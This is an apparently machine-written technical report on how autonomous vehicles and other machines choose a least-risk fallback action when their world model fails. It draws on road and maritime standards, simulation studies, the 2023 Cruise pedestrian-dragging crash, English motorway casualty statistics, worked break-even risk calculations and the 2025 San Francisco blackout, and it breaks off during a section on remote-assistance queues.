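# Choosing the least-bad fallback action when an agent's model of the world is unreliable

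## What a fallback is and why stopping is not always safest

A driverless car, a crewless ship or a walking robot chooses its next action using a world model, which is an internal representation of its surroundings and how they will change, including in response to its own actions. A car's model includes the lanes, the other vehicles and a forecast of where each vehicle will be in the next few seconds. Engineers may build the model by hand from maps, lists of detected objects and equations of motion, or train a neural network to learn it from recorded driving. Either way, the model's accuracy limits the quality of the plans.

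A machine's world model can go wrong when spray covers a camera, a radar fails, or the road contains something absent from the training data. The machine, or agent, is often still moving at that moment and has to do something. A fallback is an action the agent takes in place of the planned one because the agent, or a monitor watching it, no longer treats the plan as reliable. The signal that starts the fallback, such as a sensor fault, is the trigger.

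Most people think first of halting in place, which this report calls "the stop". It needs little information and removes the agent's own speed from any later collision, so it is a sensible baseline for judging other fallbacks. But it still has consequences. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stood still at dead traffic lights and blocked streets. Moving isn't always safe either. In the same city in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, then dragged them while trying to pull over.

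### Uncertainty and prediction error

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, not from chance in the world. Suppose a car's camera shows a dark patch on the road 80 m ahead that is either a shadow or a lost tyre. This uncertainty is epistemic because a better sensor or a second look would resolve it. Whether the driver in the next lane will swerve within three seconds is closer to chance, because even perfect sensors would leave it uncertain. Slowing down to look again may show what the patch is, but it will not show whether the other driver will swerve, so the car needs a wider gap from that driver.

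Prediction error is the gap between what the world model predicted and what the agent then observed. If the model predicts that the vehicle ahead will be 40 m away in half a second, and the radar then measures 34 m, the error is 6 m. An agent can compute this many times a second without human labels, so a large error is a convenient but imperfect trigger for a fallback. The agent can detect the error only after the prediction has failed. The error can also be large when the model is sound, for example because another driver braked hard. If a dirty camera shows an empty road, the car may predict an empty road and observe one until it crashes, so the error can be zero even when the model is useless.

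*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to break off normal driving. Many are faults or bad conditions, such as a failed power supply, flash ice or a local fog bank. Others arise when the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for. These include a sensor system that gives no reliable information. The remaining reasons, which the paper labels "epistemic uncertainties", are those the designers did not account for, including combinations of events that nobody could imagine or that were too improbable to include. A monitor can check specifically for a failed power supply, but not for a situation nobody imagined, where prediction error may be the only warning.

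### What halting does to different machines

A car that stops in a live motorway lane becomes an obstacle to traffic arriving at full speed. A vessel that stops near a burning ship or quay stays in the heat and smoke, and wind or current may carry it closer. A two-legged robot balances through constant small motor corrections, so cutting its power makes it fall, possibly onto somebody. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to be another way of flying, usually towards a place where it can land.

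Even among road vehicles, the safest fallback depends on speed and place. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, might stop immediately. The shuttle's fault is worse, but it can simply stop where it is because little around it is moving fast.

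In 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted the voluntary *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. Under the code, a ship that can no longer stay within its operating limits enters a predefined "fallback state", which can mean carrying on at reduced performance rather than stopping. Where the risk assessment calls for it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

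### The vocabulary of the road-vehicle standards

Car makers and their regulators mostly describe the end of a failed trip in terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines the levels of driving automation. The taxonomy defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a driver or an automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle can reach this condition by stopping in its current travel path, leaving the active lane first, or driving back to a depot. The taxonomy also uses "fallback" more narrowly than roboticists or shipping regulators need to. The term covers only responses to a system failure or to leaving the design domain, and an automated system's fallback always aims to bring the vehicle to a stop.

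The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the vehicle to that condition. BSI, the British standards body, defines it in *Minimal risk manoeuvre* (2023) to include both operational and tactical actions. Operational actions, such as steering to keep within a lane or braking for a sudden hazard, take milliseconds. Tactical actions, such as choosing a lane or accepting a gap in traffic, take seconds. A stop in the lane consists almost entirely of operational actions. Reaching the shoulder or an exit also requires tactical actions, which depend much more on the world model that is now in doubt. Standards writers have started with the easier manoeuvres. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) covers straight stops and stops within the lane, while the part on shoulder stops was still a draft when Kröger and Brettin wrote.

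People disagree over whether a stop in a live lane counts as a minimal risk condition. In 2022, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society published a proposal to split the term in two. The "attainable" condition would be the best state the car can reach with its current defects. The "expected" condition would be the state that a working driving system could reach in the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the two conditions differ. The car can no longer detect whether its path to the shoulder is clear, so it can attain only a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, and the driving system has failed.

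The argument for the split is that, without it, a system that could only brake in its lane would always reach its minimal risk condition, by definition. One difficulty, acknowledged in the proposal, is that nobody can draw a clean line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle (a brake actuator could belong to either). A car in trouble can choose only among things it can do, so the attainable condition is the one that matters for its choice, while the expected condition is a standard for its designers.

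### The least risk available may still be too much

The "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" means that no other option open to the vehicle carries less risk, which can be true even when every option is bad. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on a threshold that someone has to set separately. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) reserve "safe state" for a state without unreasonable risk, so a minimal risk condition above the accepted threshold is not a safe state.

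Kröger and Brettin apply this to a remote operator deciding what to do with a car that has already stopped on a motorway, though the comparison is much the same before the car stops. They argue that stopping in a traffic lane is usually unsafe and that stopping on the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk, though even that may exceed the threshold or become dangerous as traffic changes. Their ranking is a reasoned illustration without measured values, and they allow that real figures could reverse it. The more durable point is that both of the operator's choices, staying put and moving, may be unacceptable. They suggest that makers should then ask whether the car ought to have been driving on that stretch.

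Regulators have not closed this gap. In June, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN forum had approved the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The drafters have been moving away from the word "minimal". An amendment of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table, and "mitigated" at least implies only a reduction in risk. But in *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft, the engineers' association SAE pointed out that makers would have to report a car that failed to reach this condition but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, and that the text did not define an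 unsafe stop location. The maritime code is stricter on paper, since IMO asks that being in a fallback state should not result in an intolerable risk.

The fallback manoeuvre itself adds risk before the vehicle reaches a final state. Brettin and colleagues describe earlier work in which several of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its radio link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the follower reacted, and concluded that this fallback was unsafe under their assumptions. This is only one scenario, but braking in a straight line is the simplest fallback. Moving a disabled car can also be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin mention a car that swerves into a faster lane because of its fault, and one that sets off again when other drivers have come to expect it to stay put.

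Brettin and colleagues conclude that a car that stops without analysing its environment has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end up in a good place. To minimise risk, the car has to perceive its surroundings and estimate how dangerous each path would be. Yet the usual reason for the fallback is that the car's perception no longer works properly. The car can always brake, but it may have no good reason to believe that braking is the least dangerous option.

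### A car on a motorway

For example, a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the motorway lane next to the hard shoulder. Its cameras and radar still deliver data, but what they show of the road ahead is no longer reliable. Its brakes and steering work, and the next exit is 2 km away. The car can stop in its lane, move to the shoulder and stop there, or continue slowly to the exit and stop beyond it. A GlobalAutoRegs summary of proposed guidance for the UN rules lists stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder and exiting the highway as possible end states, along with the nearest parking spot.

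The illustrative figures below are based on firm braking of 5 m/s² for the stop in the lane, gentler braking of 2.5 m/s² otherwise, and a speed of 10 m/s on the way to the exit.

| Option | Time until the car is there | Distance driven | What the car most needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 5 s | about 63 m | Whether the lane is clear that far, and what is following |
| Move to the shoulder | 10 s | 125 m | Whether the shoulder exists here and is empty |
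| Continue slowly to the exit | about 195 s | 2 km | Whether the lane stays clear all the way, and whether drivers behind will notice a slow car |

Every option involves driving over some road the car cannot properly see. Stopping keeps that stretch shortest, at about 63 m, but leaves the car standing where others arrive at 25 m/s until somebody moves it. Driving on to the exit cuts the difference in speed to 15 m/s and ends in a much better place, but it means driving for more than three minutes with doubtful forward vision. The shoulder seems the obvious compromise, provided there is one and no broken-down lorry is already standing on it.

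### Five steps

Choosing between these options is a task in five steps:

1. Find out what the car still knows. A fault in forward perception may leave the map, the rear sensors and the estimate of the car's own position intact, or it may have spoiled them too.
2. Estimate the risk of each option, including the risk on the way to the final state and the risk of remaining there.
3. Apply a decision rule. The option with the lowest average harm need not be the one whose worst outcome is mildest.
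4. Prepare the options in advance, so that a path to the shoulder, the power to steer along it and an order of preference already exist when the trigger comes.
5. Test the choice against the stop, since a more elaborate fallback may turn out to do more harm than simple braking.

These steps are in logical order, which differs from the order in which they happen. Engineers have to do the preparing and most of the testing before the car leaves the depot. The car does the first three steps itself while driving, and it travels another 25 m along the motorway for every second they take.

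## Finding out what the agent still knows

A trigger indicates that something is wrong with the world model, but not which parts still work. Even a timely trigger does not guarantee a good outcome. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that watches a simulated car for faults that would stop it completing its trip. In all 30 failed runs that the paper analyses, the fallback had started but was not enough. The monitor had usually caught the fault, so the paper attributes the failures mainly to a fallback controller that could not handle dense traffic or awkward routes.

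The first step is therefore to list the information each option needs and rule out the options whose information is no longer available. The table shows this step for the motorway car. It splits stopping in the lane into two options, as ISO's standard does, because braking in a straight line needs less information than braking while following the lane.

| Option | What it needs | State in the example |
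|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Working brakes | Available |
| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering and lane markings | In doubt, because the forward cameras supply the markings |
| Shoulder stop | The same, plus side and rear perception and a detected shoulder | Good beside the car, in doubt further ahead |
| Continue slowly to the exit | Forward perception and lane markings for 2 km | In doubt, and struck out if the car can trust nothing ahead |

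A car can still make a straight stop after almost any loss of information, but the stop isn't always safe. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, a car that brakes with its wheels pointing straight ahead drifts about 2 m sideways over its 63 m stopping distance, which is enough to put part of it in the next lane or on the shoulder.

The shoulder stop requires perception well ahead of the car, because the car travels 125 m while braking gently to a stop. If its side camera has a range of only 50 m, the car can first brake in its lane for 4 s, covering 80 m and slowing to 15 m/s, and then steer onto the shoulder. It needs another 45 m to stop, which is within the camera's range.

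Slowing down also helps keep the third option, driving on slowly, available. At 10 m/s the car can stop within 20 m under gentle braking, plus the distance it covers before the brakes respond. If its forward view is still reliable for about 30 m, it can drive on at that speed, but at 25 m/s that view would be too short.

### Treating blind areas as occupied

*Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), from Keio University in Japan, does this systematically with a hazard and operability study, a method in which engineers ask what would follow if a function delivered nothing, or only part of what it should. It applies the method to pieces of information instead of individual sensors. The model car has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras, and only the two forward cameras can detect lane markings. Lidar and radar both measure the distance and speed of other vehicles,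 so losing one makes those measurements less accurate, while losing both leaves a blind area.

The study sorts the resulting hazards into three types:

- H1 makes changing lanes risky, because the car can no longer detect the shoulder or the traffic beside it.
- H2 makes both changing lanes and keeping to the lane risky, because the car has lost the lane markings.
- H3 makes braking and speed control risky, because the car has lost track of what is ahead or behind in its own lane.

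Several types can apply at once. On a strict reading of the study, if the motorway car's forward cameras are useless, it should attempt neither lane keeping nor lane changes, which leaves only the straight stop. But the researchers left satellite positioning out of their model. A car with a good map and a good estimate of its own position has another way to find its lane.

When lidar and radar have both failed in an area, the Keio strategy places a virtual object there, an imaginary vehicle or obstacle that the car must plan around. A virtual object ahead is stationary and sits where the car last recorded a vehicle. If there was none, it sits 200 m away, the reliable range of the forward sensors. A virtual object behind approaches at the speed limit from the last recorded position, or from 80 m back. A virtual object in a neighbouring lane keeps pace with the car, which rules out a lane change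 to that side.

The car then uses two measures to choose how to brake. Time-to-collision is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. The strategy treats a time-to-collision below 5 s, or a headway below 2 s, as too close. If a vehicle 50 m behind is travelling at 27 m/s while the car holds 25 m/s, the time-to-collision is 25 s. Once the car has slowed to 15 m/s, it is about 4 s, or less if we count the distance the follower has gained.

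If the car can see in both directions and nothing is too close, it brakes at 2 m/s². It brakes at 4 m/s² if the vehicle ahead is too close, and holds its speed if only the vehicle behind is too close. If there is a virtual object ahead, the car calculates how hard it must brake to stop short of it, and holds its speed for a close follower only while that figure is below 4 m/s². For the motorway car, with a vehicle last seen 100 m ahead, the figure starts at about 3.5 m/s². It reaches 4 m/s² after roughly half a second at constant speed, and from then on the car brakes whatever is behind it.

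The Keio researchers tested the strategy in three simulated motorway scenarios. In Scenario A, which is close to the running example, a car is travelling at 25 m/s when its lidar and forward radars fail, with one vehicle 100 m ahead and another 50 m behind at 27 m/s. The car held its speed three times to give the vehicle behind more room, and stopped 1.3 m short of the virtual object. The simulation counted the car as stopped at 2 m/s, so the real margin may be smaller. The researchers accept that the car might have been hit if the vehicle behind had been closer, faster or less alert. Their strategy gives priority to the object ahead because of traffic liability rules, even when that object is imaginary and the vehicle behind is real. They say this case needs more work. Liability seems a poor guide here because it concerns who would be blamed for a crash rather than how much harm the crash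 would do.

In scenario B, the car is travelling at 22 m/s when its rear sensors fail, and a vehicle 50 m behind is approaching at 30 m/s. With a simple fallback that braked constantly at 4 m/s², there was a rear-end collision after 2.75 s. The Keio strategy held the car's speed at first, then braked in stages and avoided the crash. This is the study's only comparison with a simple stop, and it covers one situation and one braking rate. The comparison also assumes that the following driver reacts within 2 s to a warning on the outside of the car.

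The third scenario, C, best shows the value of tracking what the car can still sense. The car loses its lidar and its left-hand radars, but the shoulder is on the right, so the virtual object on the left doesn't matter. The car moves across one lane and stops on the shoulder. A rule requiring an immediate stop after any serious sensor failure would have left it in the middle lane.

In all three scenarios, each failed sensor sends no data, and the strategy receives a correct list of the failed sensors. The motorway car has no such list, because its unreliable sensors are still sending data.

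### When one fault also spoils the choice

Suppose road spray coats the forward cameras and triggers the fallback. The same spray may also have coated the side camera, making it show an empty shoulder where a lorry is standing. In that case, the fault that triggered the fallback also corrupts the agent's choice of fallback. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two things that were supposed to back each other up.

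Adding a second system to check the first does not necessarily help. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that the safety channels that supervise the main driving system also rely on a perception system. The paper proposes checking the sensors and the plausibility of what they report, then replacing any value that looks wrong with a worst-case assumption. Warning signals such as prediction error, or disagreement among several models, have a similar weakness if they all draw on the same bad data.

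A better defence is to base the fallback on a source that the original fault cannot affect. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tries this with a simulated aircraft that a neural network steers along a runway using camera images. When a detector flags an image as likely to mislead the network, the controller switches to a position from GPS. Confusing runway markings can mislead the network but do not affect GPS. The method still depends on the detector flagging the bad image, and GPS cannot reveal an obstacle on the runway. Similarly, the motorway car's map and GPS can confirm that there is a shoulder at its location, but not that the shoulder is empty.

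### The Cruise crash

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a clear public example of a wrong diagnosis leading to a harmful fallback. An empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light while a woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

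*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the robotaxi's lane while it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software drops its track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
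| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips against her body |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

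Between the two stops, the robotaxi dragged her 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, wrote the technical analysis in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. It attributes the car's second movement to the software classifying the collision as a side impact. After a frontal impact, the software would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact it triggered a stop in the outermost lane. An inaccurate track of the woman led the software to misjudge her position and the kind of collision, and so to choose the wrong fallback. Just before the impact, according to an Exponent passage quoted by The Autopian, the lidar sensors supporting the collision detection system had only her raised leg in view, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software also had trouble classifying her as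 a pedestrian, but this did not affect the choice of fallback, because after a collision it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian.

A second error had a different cause, a mislabelled lane edge in the robotaxi's map. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have carried out its chosen fallback without moving, but the software rejected the spot because of the mislabelling. Koopman argues that any such system has to tolerate mapping errors because they are inevitable.

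Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault, so a monitor that looked only for such faults would probably have reported nothing. But *The Exponent Report on the Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that finding no evidence of a fault is weaker than establishing that there was none, and that Cruise redacted much of the analysis. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm behind the main report had both Cruise and its owner, GM, as clients. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports favour Cruise, though he considers the basic facts accurate enough to learn from.

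The car had better information than its fallback used. A left-hand camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software never classified or tracked them. The car had also been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away until just after the Nissan hit her, which was another clue. Readings from the wheel-speed sensors eventually triggered the stop, but the software did not connect the slipping wheel with a person. Without that stop, the car might have continued pulling over for up to 100 feet.

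### Waiting or clearing the lane

The robotaxi also had access to human help. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reports that it requested guidance from Cruise's remote assistance centre but did not wait for an answer. It stood still for about 0.05 s, too short for anyone to respond. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had already begun to pull over when the first three-second video reached the remote staff. Staff had a live connection within about five seconds of the impact, and one later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. Waiting several seconds might well have been enough to get an answer.

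Koopman concludes that a car should briefly wait for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. It should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who may be underneath it. He says pulling over is far from a universal way to minimise risk.

San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response, though the redacted investigation gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the manoeuvre as a way to minimise both safety risks and "other disruption". The company estimated that a similar failure could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. It then changed the software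 so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warned in its recall summary that moving again after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

Staying put is much more dangerous on a motorway. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars ran into stationary vehicles in live interstate lanes. Three people in the stationary vehicles died. In the five seconds it took Cruise's staff to connect, a vehicle at 25 m/s travels 125 m. The motorway car also hasn't hit anything, so somebody is far less likely to be underneath it. Koopman's case for waiting is strong after a collision on a city street, but it doesn't apply to every fallback.

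### If the diagnosis is wrong

Before committing to an option, the agent or its designers can check whether it would still be tolerable if the diagnosis were wrong. They can take each thing the information table lists as necessary for that option, suppose the agent is mistaken about it, and follow the option through to the end. This is safer than relying on engineers to think of plausible mistakes. Cruise staff dismissed the crash scenario as an "insane hypothetical" even after it had happened.

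Under this check, the robotaxi should clearly stay put. If it pulls over and the side-impact diagnosis is wrong, it may drag somebody along the road, whereas staying put after a real side impact blocks a city lane until somebody has looked at the scene.

The motorway car has no such easy choice:

- **Stop in the lane.** If the trigger was a false alarm, the car has put itself in the path of fast traffic for nothing. If its rear sensors have missed a lorry, the lorry may hit it at full speed.
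- **Move to the shoulder.** If the shoulder is not empty, the car may hit a parked vehicle or a person standing beside it. Slowing down in the lane first makes this mistake less harmful, and so does requiring both radar and a camera to show a clear shoulder, provided the original fault cannot have affected both.
- **Continue slowly to the exit.** If the forward view is unreliable even at short range, the car may hit a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s, and it runs that risk all the way there.

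None of the three clearly passes the check, but it still shows which facts are most worth confirming from a second source, starting with whether the shoulder is empty. When the car cannot confirm a fact, it has to consider both how likely each mistake is and how much harm that mistake would do.

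## Estimating the risk of stopping, continuing and moving elsewhere

Most of the danger comes during the wait if the motorway car stops in its lane, or during the drive if it continues to the exit. A fair comparison has to cover everything from the trigger until the car is back in normal traffic or on a recovery truck.

That period has three parts: getting to the stopping place, staying there and leaving again. An option's risk is roughly

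R = G + hT + L

G is the probability of harm on the way to the stopping place, and L is the probability of harm on leaving it. The hazard rate, h, is the probability of harm per minute stopped there, and T is the number of minutes. The product hT approximates the probability of harm during the stop when hT is small. At a hazard rate of 0.001 per minute, hT for an hour's wait is 0.06, and the exact probability is about 0.058.

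García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues (2026), in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, argue for counting the manoeuvre and the stopped state together, using BSI's term "minimal risk event" for the combination. Their work is on road design, and they would like motorways to have more good places to stop, such as refuge lanes set back beyond the shoulder.

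Harm means harm to anyone, including a driver who runs into the stopped car, a patient whose ambulance cannot get past it, and passengers who tire of waiting and step out into traffic. When the possible harms differ in severity, the probability of each needs to be weighted by its severity.

### Building the estimates from smaller ones

Nobody can look up G for a particular car on a particular stretch of road, but engineers can build it from quantities they can measure. Suppose something is standing on the shoulder in 2% of the places where the car might pull over, and the side sensors miss one such obstacle in ten. If every miss leads to a crash, G is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002. If the side sensors are blind, they miss every obstacle and G rises to 0.02. (Both figures leave out the chance of hitting something else on the way.)

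The hazard rate, h, breaks down in a similar way. To use invented numbers, if 20 vehicles a minute come up behind a car stopped in the lane, and one driver in 20,000 fails to brake or swerve in time, h is 0.001 a minute. A driver has to drift out of the lane to hit a car on the shoulder, so the failure rate there might be one in 200,000, which would make h 0.0001 a minute. At night, fewer vehicles arrive, but a larger share of their drivers may be tired or drunk, so h could be higher or lower than during the day.

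The failure rate depends on who or what is driving the vehicles behind. NTSB (2026) investigated the two crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles on interstates, and listed alcohol-impaired driving and the limitations of partly automated driving systems among the safety issues. An estimate of h from older crash records would not reflect any change that such systems make to the traffic.

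### What the official collision figures measure

England's motorways are a good source of real values because some have a permanent hard shoulder and others have none. On "all lane running" motorways the former shoulder carries traffic, so a car that breaks down between two emergency areas may have to stop in a live lane. The Independent reported figures for 2016 to 2020 from National Highways, the state-owned company that runs the network. Crashes involving a stopped vehicle killed or seriously injured 0.19 people per hundred million vehicle miles on all lane running motorways, and 0.09 on conventional ones.

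For 2017 to 2021, Auto Express' *Smart motorways are safer unless your car breaks down* gives 0.21 and 0.10, and 0.07 for "controlled" motorways, which have variable speed limits but keep the shoulder. The magazine states these rates per billion miles, but it appears to mean per hundred million, which would make them ten times higher. Nine casualties a year at 0.19 per hundred million miles implies about 4.7 billion miles of traffic, close to the 5.1 billion that National Highways' *Road Safety Performance Overview* gives for all lane running motorways in 2018.

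Roads without a shoulder therefore had two to three times as many of these casualties for the same traffic. The Office of Rail and Road, which monitors National Highways, checked the calculations and found no errors. The comparison with controlled motorways is probably fairer, since both have variable speed limits, though the roads may differ in other ways.

These figures count casualties per mile of passing traffic, but the motorway car needs a hazard rate, which here is the risk per minute of standing still. They also compare types of road rather than places to stop. A road can have a high casualty rate because many vehicles stop in its lanes, because they stand there for a long time, or because each minute is especially dangerous. To isolate the risk per minute, we would need to know the total time vehicles spent stopped in live lanes. Nine casualties a year would mean a rate of 0.0009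 a minute if that total were 10,000 minutes, but 0.00009 if it were 100,000.

National Highways is collecting data on the number and duration of live-lane stops. But in its *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026), the Office of Rail and Road expects no firm conclusions before 2028 about whether recent safety measures have reduced them, and possibly none even then. For now, anyone estimating h for an English motorway has to guess one of the two quantities it is calculated from.

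Two other official statistics are easy to misuse here because they describe the risk to an average vehicle, which hardly ever stops in a live lane. According to National Highways' *The safety of smart motorways*, only about 4% of collisions on its network involve a moving vehicle hitting a stopped one. National Highways' *Smart motorways third year progress report* found that motorways without a permanent shoulder had lower overall rates of death and serious injury than conventional ones. The motorway car is about to stop in a live lane, so the relevant risk is the one faced by vehicles that have already stopped.

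The hazard rate also changes during the stop. Many English motorways without a shoulder have radar that detects stopped vehicles, so operators can close the lane with a red X on the overhead signs. In tests at 25 sites in 2025, this equipment detected 85% of stopped vehicles and took 16.2 seconds on average to raise an alert. A vehicle travelling at 25 m/s covers about 400 m in that time, so the drivers nearest to the stopped car get no warning from the signs.

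Once the signs are on, or a queue has formed behind the car, h probably falls, although the queue moves some of the danger to its back, where the next fast driver arrives. A single average rate therefore understates the risk in the first minute in the lane and overstates it in later minutes.

### The break-even time

Moving to the shoulder adds some risk immediately but reduces the risk of each minute spent waiting. The break-even time is the wait at which the added and avoided risks are the same. It equals the extra risk of the move divided by the difference between the hazard rates of waiting in the lane and waiting on the shoulder.

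Suppose moving to the shoulder adds 0.002 to the probability of harm, compared with braking in the lane. Waiting then adds 0.001 a minute in the lane and 0.0001 a minute on the shoulder, a difference of 0.0009. Moving is safer overall if the wait is longer than 0.002 ÷ 0.0009, or about 2.2 minutes. If the side sensors are blind and moving adds 0.02 instead, it is safer only if the wait is longer than about 22 minutes.

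The break-even time depends on uncertain estimates of hazard rates and crash severity. If both hazard rates were a tenth as high, which is consistent with the English figures, the car with working side sensors would also break even at 22 minutes. Suppose instead that a crash on the way to the shoulder happens at low speed and does a quarter of the harm of being hit from behind at 25 m/s. The severity-weighted risk of moving then falls from 0.002 to 0.0005, and the car breaks even after 33 seconds.

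A hazard concentrated at the start has a similar effect. If staying in the lane carries a risk of 0.003 in the first minute, before anyone has warned the traffic, the accumulated risk of staying equals the risk of moving after about 41 seconds.

The same calculation works for the third option, moving elsewhere. Suppose driving at 10 m/s with doubtful forward vision carries a risk of 0.002 a minute. The trip to the exit takes 195 seconds, so its risk is 0.0065, and waiting beyond the exit adds almost none. The table does not include the risk of setting off again after the wait.

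| Option | Getting there | Each minute of waiting | Total, 1-minute wait | Total, 10-minute wait | Total, 60-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Move to the shoulder | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Move to the shoulder, side sensors blind | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0201 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Continue slowly to the exit | 0.0065 | about 0 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 |

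With working side sensors, stopping in the lane is safest for a one-minute wait, stopping on the shoulder for ten minutes and driving to the exit for an hour. The exit becomes safer than the shoulder at 45 minutes. With blind side sensors, the exit becomes safer than the lane after 6.5 minutes, so the shoulder's 22-minute threshold matters only if the car cannot reach the exit. It may well be unable to, because the figure of 0.002 a minute assumes that the car can still see far enough ahead to stop at low speed. If it cannot, the exit is no longer an option, as in the information table.

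If the car cannot determine whether its side sensors are blind, it has two values of G, one for each case, and needs a decision rule to combine them.

The length of the wait is rarely certain either. Because the risk grows in proportion to time, the break-even time should be compared with the average wait, which can be much longer than the typical one. Suppose nine waits in ten last one minute and the tenth lasts 30 minutes. Most waits are well below the break-even time of 2.2 minutes, but the rare long ones raise the average to 3.9 minutes, so moving to the shoulder is less risky than staying in the lane for the whole wait. Long waits tend to happen when something has gone wrong for many cars at once.

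### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. The state's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, asked what had happened to the cars. In a filing of 30 January, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing and stands still until someone answers. Waymo says this caused no notable trouble for most of the afternoon. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers took longer, so some cars remained stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

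The filing reports 1,593 "stoppage events", the commission's term for stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot go on without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on autonomously. Staff or others had to retrieve the rest by hand. Waymo warns that not all the stops involved dark signals. Some may have been due to congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or routine conditions such as a crowded merge. It also says that it is not always possible to tell without an expert review whether the car needed the help.

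The 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes each, so they add up to at least 53 hours of standing. The 96% figure is based only on how the stops ended, so it would include a car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove off. The commission had asked about duration, but the filing gives only the 120-second threshold, so an outsider cannot work out hT for that evening.

The cars handled most dark junctions well that day. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes a company statement that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The trouble came from the crossings where a car needed an answer from a person.

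Smith also argues that level 3 of SAE's scale may better describe a car that simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, because a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without relying on a human. He thinks the jams show why the definition of that condition needs a minimum standard that would rule out some stopped states. Whichever level applies, a robotaxi waiting at a dark junction poses the same hazard as one that has chosen to stop there as its fallback.

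### How simultaneous requests lengthen every stop

An ordinary request gets a prompt answer, so T is short and stopping to ask has little downside. Prompt answers depend on the cars asking at different times. The following illustration uses invented rates, not Waymo's.

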